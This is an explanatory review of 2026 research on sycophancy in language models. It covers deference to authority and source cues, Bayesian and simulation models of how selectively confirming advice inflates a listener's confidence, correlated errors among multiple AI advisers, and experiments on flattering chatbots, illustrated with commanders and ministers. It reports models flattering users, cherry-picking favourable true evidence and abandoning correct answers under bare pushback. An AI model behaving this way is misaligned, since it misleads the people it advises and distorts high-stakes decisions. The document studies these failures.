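Medical rank produces the steepest effects. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small models on medical licensing exam questions, each followed by a hint that a certain kind of person "thinks the answer is B". The hint was always wrong, and only the person it was attributed to changed. It had almost no effect when it came from a first-year medical student, but when it came from a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B.

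It isn't clear how far accuracy fell. The paper describes these as questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%, but it gives a baseline of roughly 60%. The physician's hint lowered accuracy by 66 to 85 percentage points if the baseline was 100%, or by about 26 to 45 points if it was 60%. The order of the ranks is the same either way.

One example shows how such an error could get past a careful reader. The question asks what would be in the urine of a man with type 1 diabetes who has gone three days without insulin. Gemma worked out the physiology correctly with and without the physician's hint, but with the hint it then picked an option that contradicted its reasoning.

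*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tried the same design on 11 models, adding mathematics, law and correct hints. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without a hint. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, and one from a physician lowered it by 35.6 points. The physician's wrong hint also made the model more confident. The results were less consistent elsewhere, and the medical results deserve more weight. On the mathematics questions, many of the models started out close to guessing, and Qwen 2.5 14B became more accurate after wrong hints of every rank, which suggests that its baseline was a poor measure of what it knew.

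Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested larger models, including GPT-5.4. After a model chose an answer, they offered it a new, incorrect option in one of three ways. In the neutral prompt, they asked it to consider the option. In the assertive prompt, they wrote "I believe the correct answer is" followed by the option. In the authoritative prompt, they reported that the attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it. Models generally switched more often as the prompts became more authoritative. The paper calls this the effect of the user's expertise, but the authority in the third prompt is someone other than the user, as in the two medical studies.

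### Why the results conflict

Model size can't be the main explanation for the difference, even though the negative result comes from models with only about 7 billion parameters, because Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both experiments. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, it barely responded to a user's claimed expertise, but in the study by Joswin and colleagues it gave way to the physician on most questions. Most of the difference must come from how the experiments were designed.

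The most likely explanation is whether the opinion comes from the user or from someone else. Researchers call a claim by the person asking a user cue and a claim by a third party or document a source cue, and the large effects of status all come from source cues. Kumar and Chopra found signs that models process the two separately. In three families of models, they identified the internal activity associated with each cue and then removed it. Removing the source signal reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user signal reduced it by at most about 11. A developer could therefore train a model not to flatter its users without much reducing its deference to documents. This may already have happened with GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which ignored the self-declared expert and followed the source.

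Older models fit this pattern less well. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that models agreed more with "I believe" than with "They believe", so the user influenced them more than a third party did. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A user who insisted on an answer swayed them more than a professor who specialized in the topic. Users may have lost this greater influence as developers worked on sycophancy towards them, but no experiment here followed one developer's models over time to check.

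The kind of label could matter too. Anyone can claim to be "advanced", but an institution has to certify a "board-certified physician", and models have presumably read a lot of text in which physicians correct students. The user's expertise also has to match the subject of the question. The exam questions in *When Truth Is Overridden* cover 57 subjects, and if most of the advanced users were computer scientists, a model would have been right to give their views on anatomy no extra weight. In the medical studies, the physician was always answering medical questions.

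Studies can also miss a real effect of rank because most researchers count changed answers, and an answer changes only if a suggestion's influence exceeds the model's initial preference for its own answer. Yao and colleagues measure influence and initial preference separately. Suppose a stranger's suggestion multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 8, and a professor's multiplies them by 12. If the model initially favours its own answer by 4 to 1, both suggestions change its answer. If it favours its own answer by 100 to 1, neither does. The professor's status affects the count only when the initial odds are between 8 and 12 to 1.

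Post-training makes models hold their answers much more firmly, multiplying the preferred answer's lead (in log-odds) by about 2 to 20. Yao and colleagues point out that a firmer model changes its answer less often even though it gives the suggestion no less weight. They also found that merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half as much influence as the professor's endorsement. Some of the apparent deference in multiple-choice tests therefore comes from naming a letter.

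Guo and colleagues also found that models switched answers more often when they were uncertain. They asked each model the same question up to 100 times and calculated the entropy of its answers, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of runs that gave each answer. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and 1 if it splits evenly between two. Even at zero entropy, models switched to the new wrong option 10% to 29% of the time on average, depending on the subject, compared with 30% to 40% when they were uncertain. Authority increased switching in Mistral and Qwen 2.5 even when the model had been certain, while in GPT-5.4 it changed only how switching rose with uncertainty.

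A well-calibrated model should be uncertain about questions of war and policy. If GPT-5.4's pattern carries over to them, an authority would have little effect on what a model says about the dates of a treaty, and more on what it says about whether the other side will honour it.

### Conviction, phrasing and memory

Leaders are more likely than other users to state a view as settled and to expect people to give way. Both habits measurably affect models, whoever the speaker is.

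*Ask Don't Tell* (2026), by Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, found that models are more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so when the user professes certainty, according to Kumar and Chopra's summary. Yao and colleagues also found that "I'm quite sure the answer is B" and "I insist" swayed models more than "I think the answer might be B". When the user reported someone else's view, however, a professor who "insisted" swayed models less than one who "said". So models seem to agree more with users who express conviction of their own, and the user of an adviser model would be the leader.

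The timing of a user's suggestion matters even more than its wording. When the user wrote "I think the answer is" and a wrong option before the question, the fully trained models in the same study followed the suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they had otherwise answered correctly. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, they followed it on 61% to 100%. Most of the models gave up answers they were confident in almost as readily as answers they were less sure of. Yao and colleagues regard this as compliance, because a response to evidence would have depended on how sure the model was at first.

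When a user objected with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no argument or alternative, the trained models still dropped between 6% and 52% of the answers they had held most firmly. The versions without such training mostly kept theirs. The commander's doubt about the clinic was an objection of this kind. But the models in these tests were small and answered with a single letter, and the newest flagship models may resist such objections much better.

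The effect of stored information about the user on agreement varies by model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without information from those conversations. A short profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1.

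Some of the increase did not depend on the user, since Llama 4 Scout gave 15% more agreeable advice after a long artificial conversation that contained no information about anyone. Explanations of political topics, which the students themselves rated, moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from past conversations, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A minister who has used the same assistant for a year has given it far more to infer from than the students did in two weeks.

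### When deferring to an expert is reasonable

Most of these experiments count it as a failure when a model follows an expert, because the researchers have made sure that the expert is wrong, which is information the model doesn't have. Suppose the model gives answer C a 60% chance and splits the other 40% evenly among A, B and D. A physician then says B. If physicians get such questions right 90% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, the physician is 27 times as likely to say B when B is right as when C is right (0.9 against 0.033). B was 4.5 times less likely than C before the physician spoke and is now 6 times more likely, so a rational adviser would switch to B.

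Suppose a first-year student who is right 40% of the time says B instead. The student is only twice as likely to say B if B is right than if C is right, so C stays ahead by more than 2 to 1. A perfectly rational adviser would therefore change many answers in response to the physician and hardly any in response to the first-year student, which is the same kind of ranking that Joswin and colleagues found.

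The results with correct hints support this reading. For the DeepSeek model, a physician's correct hint raised accuracy by 38.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 35.6. If those figures apply to a physician who is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, following the hints improves accuracy overall as long as the physician is right more than about 48% of the time. Most physicians are presumably right more often than that on licensing questions, so following them would be sensible for this model.

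Expertise doesn't justify deference when it is irrelevant to the question or when the model has already taken it into account. The calculation above assumes that the physician and the model err independently. A commander who has read only the intelligence file that the model has read adds her judgment of it, which may be valuable, but no new facts about the town. If she formed her view by reading the model's own first assessment, her agreement adds almost nothing. Repeating the view more forcefully also adds nothing, so the large effect of a bare objection is better evidence of sycophancy than the effect of a physician's title.

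If the commander adds new information, for example that she watched drone footage an hour ago and saw the clinic standing empty, the model should change its assessment. It should also state that the change rests on her account of the footage, so that a later reader can check it. If it removed the clinic without explanation, that reader couldn't tell whether the model had responded to evidence or simply deferred to her.

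Leaders also have the authority to make decisions, which is separate from knowing the facts. A commander may be entitled to strike a building now rather than wait, and a model that drafts her order is doing its job, but her authority doesn't make her right about how many people are inside. Botas and colleagues make a similar distinction when they suggest that models should carry out the task while flagging doubtful premises.

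Their scores don't show how much deference a leader should get, because they chose claims on which users were unlikely to have information the model lacked. A commander often has such information, so a score of zero would be too low for her. Guo and colleagues propose adjusting the model to its audience, so that one assisting a physician defers more readily than one advising patients. That works for diagnosis, where the physician is usually better informed. But a head of government is an expert on some parts of a crisis and an amateur on others, and one conversation often covers both, so no single setting would suit it.

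According to Yao and colleagues, a model behaving well in their tests would keep a firmly held answer when someone objected without giving a reason, give a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and yield less when it had been more certain. None of the 13 versions did all three, but each behaviour appeared in at least one version, so there is no obvious reason a developer couldn't combine them.

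### Generals, ministers and chief executives

None of these experiments gave anyone the rank of general, minister or chief executive. The closest titles were senior legal counsel, attending physician and panel of senior economists, which all imply knowledge of the subject. A general's rank also implies knowledge, but it carries power over the people who will act on the answer as well. It is unknown whether models respond to that power. Their training data includes many scenes of officers deferring to generals and a lot of criticism of politicians, so the two kinds of rank could have different or even opposite effects.

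Powerful users could get more agreement than others even if rank itself has no effect on the model. This could happen if they state their views with certainty, give instructions instead of asking questions, and push back on answers they dislike, since those are the conditions under which models in these experiments agreed most. It depends on how leaders actually write to models, and a cautious minister who asks open questions might get franker advice than a stubborn private citizen.

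The leader's view may also reach the model inside a document. Suppose the commander tells her staff that the town is empty, an officer writes it into the daily summary, and someone uploads the summary to the adviser model as an approved report. Her opinion is now a source cue, the kind of cue GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 deferred to most. If the model then cites the summary to her, it will look to her like independent confirmation. An intelligence report that contradicts her can still protect her, but only if its writers reached their own conclusions.

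The trivia experiments probably exaggerate this danger. Their prompts contained a single note and nothing that contradicted it, whereas a real file contains many documents, some of which disagree. Kumar and Chopra also tested placing the endorsement inside a retrieved document. Removing the internal source signal still reduced agreement with the wrong answer by about 20 to 31 points, so the models had been deferring to the endorsement there too. They didn't test a live search system or what a model does next.

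A model may defer to an expert writing style even when no title is given. Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it read correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, with no mention of who had written them. Subtracting the difference made the model less likely to follow a wrong hint from a named expert, which suggests that it processes expert-sounding prose and expert titles in partly the same way. This may matter for staff papers, which are written to sound authoritative even when they repeat what the boss thinks.

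A direct test could extend the two-officer comparison by also varying the user's rank, from lieutenant to general, and whether the user claims to have seen anything that isn't in the file. The test would measure the gap between the model's assessments for users with each of the two leanings. If the gap widens with rank when the user claims no extra information, the model may be responding to status, although some widening could reflect a fair guess that generals judge such files better. If the gap is the same at every rank, then rank doesn't increase the model's usual tendency to agree with the user.

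## How confirming advice misleads even a rational listener

A commander might still reach a sound view when her adviser model tilts towards her leaning, but only if she understands how the model selects what to tell her. If she misunderstands that, she will go wrong even if she reasons perfectly and has no particular wish to hear good news.

### Batista and Griffiths' model

Batista and Griffiths describe a listener who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. She has seen some initial evidence, d0, and gives each of several hypotheses a probability. She tells the adviser that she favours one of them, h*. The adviser replies with a new piece of evidence, d1, and she updates:

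p(h | d1, d0) ∝ p(d1 | h) p(h | d0)

She multiplies her old belief in each hypothesis h by how likely the new evidence would be if h were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives her new beliefs.

A candid adviser ignores h* and passes on evidence as the world produces it. Over many exchanges, the listener shifts her belief toward the hypothesis that best predicts the evidence. If one of her hypotheses is true, her belief in it approaches 100%.

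A confirming adviser instead draws d1 from p(d | h*), so the listener gets the kind of evidence she would expect to see if her favoured hypothesis, h*, were true. She doesn't know that the adviser chose the evidence to fit h*, so she applies the same formula and treats the fit as information about the world. Her confidence in h* keeps rising, although nothing she hears depends on whether h* is true.

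The derivation doesn't assume that the listener is vain or biased. The adviser doesn't have to lie either, because a model that learned in preference training to pick favourable points could take them all from an accurate file.

### A plan with a 60% chance of being sound

Suppose the commander gives her plan a 60% chance of being sound, but it is unsound. An assessment of the plan consists of separate points, each favourable or unfavourable. Each point has a 60% chance of being favourable if the plan is sound and a 30% chance if it is unsound.

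In odds, a 60% belief is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A favourable point is twice as likely if the plan is sound (0.6 / 0.3), so it doubles the odds. An unfavourable point multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. After three points, she holds one of four beliefs, depending on how many points were favourable. Each point has a 30% chance of being favourable in candid advice, which is the true rate, and a 60% chance in confirming advice, which is the rate for a sound plan.

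| Favourable points out of three | Her belief that the plan is sound | Chance with candid advice | Chance with confirming advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 3% | 22% |
| 2 | 77% | 19% | 43% |
| 1 | 49% | 44% | 29% |
| 0 | 22% | 34% | 6% |

We can find where she typically ends up by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. She starts at ln 1.5 = 0.405. A favourable point adds 0.693 and an unfavourable one subtracts 0.560.

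- With candid advice, the average point moves her by 0.3 × 0.693 − 0.7 × 0.560 = −0.184. After three points she is at 0.405 − 3 × 0.184 = −0.147, a belief of about 46%.
- With confirming advice, the average point moves her by 0.6 × 0.693 − 0.4 × 0.560 = +0.192. After three points she is at 0.405 + 3 × 0.192 = 0.981, or about 73%.
- With an adviser who reports only favourable points, her odds double three times, from 1.5 to 12, and 12 / 13 is about 92%.

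The gap widens as the conversation goes on. After 20 points, candid advice typically brings her down to about 4%, and confirming advice takes her to about 99%.

Now suppose she knows that the adviser reports only favourable points. She was certain to hear three favourable points whether or not the plan was sound, so hearing them multiplies her odds by 1 / 1 and her estimate should stay at 60%.

That answer assumes that the adviser can always find three favourable points. If the file contains only ten points, the chance of finding at least three favourable ones is about 99% for a sound plan and 62% for an unsound one. Hearing three is then weak evidence for the plan, and the commander should raise her confidence from 60% to about 71%. If the file contains thirty points, the adviser would almost certainly find three whether or not the plan is sound, so her confidence should stay at 60%. A commander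 who doesn't know how many points the adviser had to choose from can't make this correction properly.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such advice leaves the average belief of a group of these listeners unchanged. In a group of 100 commanders who all start at 60%, sixty tell the adviser that they think the plan is sound and forty that they think it isn't, and each hears three points drawn to fit what they said. The sixty end up at 69% on average and the forty at 46%, so the average over all 100 is still 60%. (The 69% is lower than the 73% above because it averages final percentages rather than amounts of evidence.) The average would be the same whether or not the plan was sound, so the group has learned nothing. Yet if the conversations continued, about sixty commanders would become nearly certain that the plan was sound and about forty that it wasn't.

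### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. A natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it can't show that the guess is wrong, whereas 2-8-14 can because it fits only the true rule.

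Each participant saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. After each sequence, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that chose the sequences in different ways. The three specially instructed chatbots in the table were meant to show only sequences that fit the true rule, so the researchers manipulated which of the fitting sequences people saw.

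| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the default chatbot did about as badly as those using the one instructed to confirm. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. They also lost confidence, which was mostly justified because about seven in ten still had the wrong rule. Among people who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one.

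The effect on confidence is better established than the effect on discovery. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. The random group's results may also look better than they should, because 16% of its members gave no final confidence rating, compared with under 2% of the confirming group.

A fifth chatbot was told to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, but not which sequences to show. With it, 11.8% of people found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. This suggests the choice of examples does more harm than the praise. The abstract of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports the same pattern in experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. One-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

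In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, a commentary on the study, Marcus suggests that the study may have implications for decisions about war. The experiment gives only limited support for that, because the puzzle took about five minutes, nothing depended on the answer, and participants had no other way to test their guesses. But it does show that ordinary people can fail to correct for selective examples, as the model predicts.

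### What happens over a long conversation

Chandra and colleagues simulate conversations of up to 100 rounds. The user starts out 50% confident in a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, more often the one she thinks is more likely. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. In some rounds it gives whichever response best supports what she just said, and the share of these rounds is its sycophancy rate. In the other rounds it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.

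The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. They haven't proved the result as a theorem, but they report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on the particular numbers.

The simulated chatbot only supports the user's latest statement, even if she said the opposite a round earlier, and has no goal of convincing her of anything. If she becomes certain of a falsehood, it is because her opinion influenced the evidence she heard and that evidence then strengthened her opinion. This shows that a dangerous belief can develop even when the chatbot has no hidden aim.

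When the chatbot could invent evidence, false certainty was very rare at a sycophancy rate of zero, clearly more common at 10%, and occurred in half of all conversations at 100%. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, generally did less harm.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which evidence to report. In the simulation, a single piece of evidence supports the falsehood 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of two pieces supports it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. A user who already believes the falsehood will therefore hear support for it in 64% of the sycophantic replies, all of it true. Once the sycophancy rate passes about 42%, she hears more support than contradiction overall. If the chatbot can invent evidence, that happens at about 17%. *Escape from Delusional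 Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) uses a different mathematical model and also finds a critical threshold beyond which flattery amplifies a user's initial view.

Evidence for the falsehood is easier to find when there is more material to choose from. With five pieces of evidence, the chance that at least one supports it rises to 92%, and an intelligence file may contain hundreds.

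### When the user knows the chatbot may flatter

Chandra and colleagues also simulate an informed user, who knows how the chatbot works but not its sycophancy rate. She estimates the rate as she goes from how closely the replies follow her opinions. A very sycophantic chatbot is easy to detect, so she ignores most of what it tells her and her confidence stays near 50%. Moderate sycophancy is harder to correct for, because some replies are informative and she can't tell which. When the chatbot could invent evidence, informed users reached false certainty significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%. Above 50%, false certainty became less common as the rate rose.

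A chatbot restricted to the truth misled an informed user more often than one that could make things up. The researchers suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. A well-briefed commander would therefore have the most trouble detecting flattery that relies on selective support.

These effects are statistically clear but small. A standard result in probability limits how often accurate reasoning can make someone very confident in a falsehood. If the user starts at 50% confidence and understands the chatbot correctly, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. This limit doesn't apply to uninformed users, which is why their rate can reach one half.

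But leaders often act on less than 99% confidence. If a commander starts at 50% and would order the strike at 80%, the chance of reaching that threshold when the belief is false is at most 1 in 4. The same limit applies to candid advice, since honest evidence is sometimes misleading.

### Whether real listeners discount flattery

Real people may distrust flattery without any calculation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people lost trust in a chatbot that was both very friendly and very agreeable, because they saw its agreement as inauthentic or manipulative. People may also give AI too little weight in general. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) estimates that workers gave information from an AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, although the AI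 still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points.

Discounting all advice by the same amount only slows the error. If the commander gave each point a quarter of its proper weight, three favourable points from a one-sided adviser would still raise her from 60% to about 72%. She would also lose much of the benefit of good advice, because three points of candid advice would typically lower her only to about 57%, instead of 46%. The listener who correctly stays at 60% instead asks how likely she was to hear these points if the plan were bad.

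Warning people about the flattery doesn't seem to produce that kind of correction. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. Some people saw a permanent banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and made them rate it as less objective. It had no reliable effect on how right they thought they had been, or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

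The experiment could have missed a small benefit, and judging one's own conduct in a quarrel differs from judging a military plan. Even so, a commander who says "I know it flatters me" may still use the tool's answers the same way she did before.

### New information and other sources

The strictest version of the model also assumes that the adviser's evidence contains no information about the world, but real AI models often tell people things they didn't know. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the depolarization in their experiment to such information, because their slanted chatbot still raised considerations people had neglected.

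Suppose the adviser in the 60% example picks some points because they are favourable and reports the rest candidly. If it picks fewer than about one point in five that way, a commander who doesn't suspect this will still drift towards the truth on average. If it picks more, she will drift towards believing in the bad plan. The exact threshold depends on the numbers in the example, but below it the new information outweighs the flattery, so a measurably sycophantic adviser can still be better than none.

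Evidence improves a person's estimate only if she has not already counted it. Suppose the commander reached 60% partly because of a report about mobile launchers, and the adviser model then cites the same report as a favourable point. If she counts it again, she doubles her odds from 1.5 to 3, and her estimate rises to 75% although she has learned nothing new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this error correlation neglect, or treating overlapping sources as if they were independent. Bennouna shows that correlation neglect can make a worker less accurate when the AI is more capable, and that trusting the AI too little may partly compensate.

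Staff, allies and newspapers can correct a leader, but it takes some effort. In the example, after three favourable points have raised the commander's confidence to 92%, it takes about four unfavourable ones to bring it back to 60%. Those points have to come from people whose views don't depend on the same conversation.

Staff who use the same kind of chatbot may fail that test. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extends the simulation by having the user talk to a colleague afterwards. Ten rounds of conversation with a user of a fully sycophantic chatbot shifted the colleague's beliefs by about 10%. Informed users almost never became deluded, but they passed on 85–95% as much distortion as uninformed users did. Restricting the chatbot to true statements cut the distortion by about 85%.

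The finding about informed users may be less alarming than it sounds, because Konigsberg measures distortion against what the colleague would have believed if the user had consulted an impartial chatbot. By that measure, an informed user who learned nothing, and so had nothing to pass on, would count as a source of distortion. This is still a loss for a headquarters, because the commander doesn't get a correction that a staff officer should have brought.

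### When several assistants agree

A leader might try to guard against flattery by consulting several assistants. Suppose three assistants each judge plans correctly 70% of the time, and all three endorse hers. If they make their mistakes independently, and sound and unsound plans are equally common, the endorsement is right about 93% of the time. If all three are the same model under different names and make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time, the same as with one assistant. The leader sees three endorsements in both cases. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a unanimous panel is entirely right or entirely wrong.

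Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The n judges count as n independent judges if ρ is 0 and as only one if ρ is 1. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, so it doesn't directly give the probability that a majority is right.

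Consulting assistants from different companies is better than consulting copies of one assistant, but not by as much as a leader might expect. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Adding five small open-weight models to a group of six leading ones raised the group's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the small models were much less accurate, and the majority vote of the three leading models alone was still slightly more accurate than that of the mixed group.

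When models share an origin, their errors can overlap almost completely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two Llama models from Meta, a language model and apparently an extension of it that could also read images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Three products with different names and interfaces may be similarly related, and a minister's office might not know.

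Asking one assistant the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unknown quantities. Averaging a model's repeated answers removed random variation but left the error that the model made every time. Different models also tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

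The closest available evidence on the kinds of questions leaders ask comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, some of them geopolitical. These are older models, and the figure overstates their shared mistakes because when an unlikely event happens, every reasonable forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned independently.

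None of these tests included a user who already favoured one answer. A commander who tells three assistants that she favours the strike pushes all three toward the same answer, so their agreement could be even weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. She would learn more from an officer who read the file without knowing her view, or from running the two-officer comparison on a single assistant. An objection from an assistant that usually agrees with her deserves more weight, because the assistant objected despite its tendency to agree.

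## Whether flattering advice changes what people decide

A commander can grow more confident in a plan without acting any differently, so evidence about beliefs settles only half of premise 3. The experiments on what people then do seem to contradict one another. In some, flattering chatbots made people hold more firmly to their positions, but in the broadest one, a flattering chatbot brought people who disagreed closer together. Most of this apparent contradiction arises because the experiments compared the flattering chatbot with different things.

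### Three comparison cases

Suppose 100 commanders all lean towards ordering the same bad strike. Eighty would order it if they consulted nobody, 70 after talking to a flattering model, 60 after talking to their staff, and 50 after talking to a candid model. The flattering model would then lead to ten fewer bad strikes than no advice, ten more than advice from staff, and twenty more than advice from a candid model.

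Comparing a sycophantic AI with a candid one matters most for the argument about sycophancy, because nothing else about the adviser changes. Comparing it with no AI shows whether people would be better off deciding alone. Human advisers are closest to what a headquarters would give up by using AI, since leaders seldom decide alone and consulting a model takes time away from staff.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

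The best experiment comparing AI with no AI is the one in which Conlon and Schwardmann measured their chatbot's slant. In March 2026, they recruited 1,500 Americans online and gave each of them ten of thirty decision problems. These came from an earlier research project, so the researchers couldn't pick ones that suited a particular result. The problems included working out a tax bill, sharing $3 with a stranger, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

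Participants read a problem and said which of two directions they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, chat with a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or chat with one given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes.

The researchers defined polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned "up" (towards sharing more, for example) and those who leaned "down". The table gives choices in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's choices on a task normally vary.

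| | No chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's points that favoured the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Shift among people leaning up | – | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Shift among people leaning down | – | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The baseline chatbot moved both groups towards the middle, even though it favoured arguments for the user's leaning by 29 points. The gap between the groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Choices moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was statistically significant in only ten of them, even by a lenient standard. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed any real sign of polarization.

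People may have learned something from the chat. On tasks with a correct answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the baseline chat than without it, which is hard to explain if the chatbot only added noise. Their certainty about their answers also rose by about the same amount.

The more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices roughly as they would have been with no chat. It therefore did not polarize people, but it removed most of the baseline chatbot's effect, which shows that participants weren't immune to flattery. The most worrying result for a leader is that it raised people's certainty more than the baseline chatbot did while reducing their errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant.

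The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect somewhat. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and a person who was already going to choose "yes" can only move towards "no", so any disturbance will look like depolarization. When the researchers used people's stated certainty instead of those choices, the overall effect fell to 0.13. People can also move closer together and decide worse, as when someone who leaned the right way drifts to the middle. Only the accuracy result bears on whether people decided better, and only for tasks that have a right answer.

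Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the baseline chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to polarize choices. Only six predicted that the baseline chatbot would depolarize choices even though its sycophancy pushes toward polarization.

The experiment did not include a candid chatbot, but the two it tested allow a rough estimate of the effect one would have had. Increasing the slant from 29 points to 59 reduced depolarization by about 0.18 standard deviations. If every point of slant has the same effect, a chatbot with no slant would have brought choices closer together by about 0.39 standard deviations, and the baseline chatbot's flattery cancelled nearly half of the effect of its information. A line through two points is weak evidence, but the pattern across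 the thirty tasks gives a similar figure, about 0.35.

The slant in the chatbot's points also predicted the effect on choices better than its agreeable tone did, and praise was the weakest predictor. An army that removed the compliments from its adviser model but left the selective support would leave the stronger influence on decisions in place.

### Personal quarrels

The best-known evidence of harm is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). In the first two of its three experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. In one story, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at the home of his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third experiment,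 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

The supportive replies made people surer that they were in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 in the real ones. They also made people less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 in the real ones. When people wrote to the other party, half apologised or admitted fault after a supportive reply, compared with three quarters after a critical one.

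After discussing their own quarrels, people also trusted the supportive chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the reply more than participants who were told it came from AI, but it swayed them no more.

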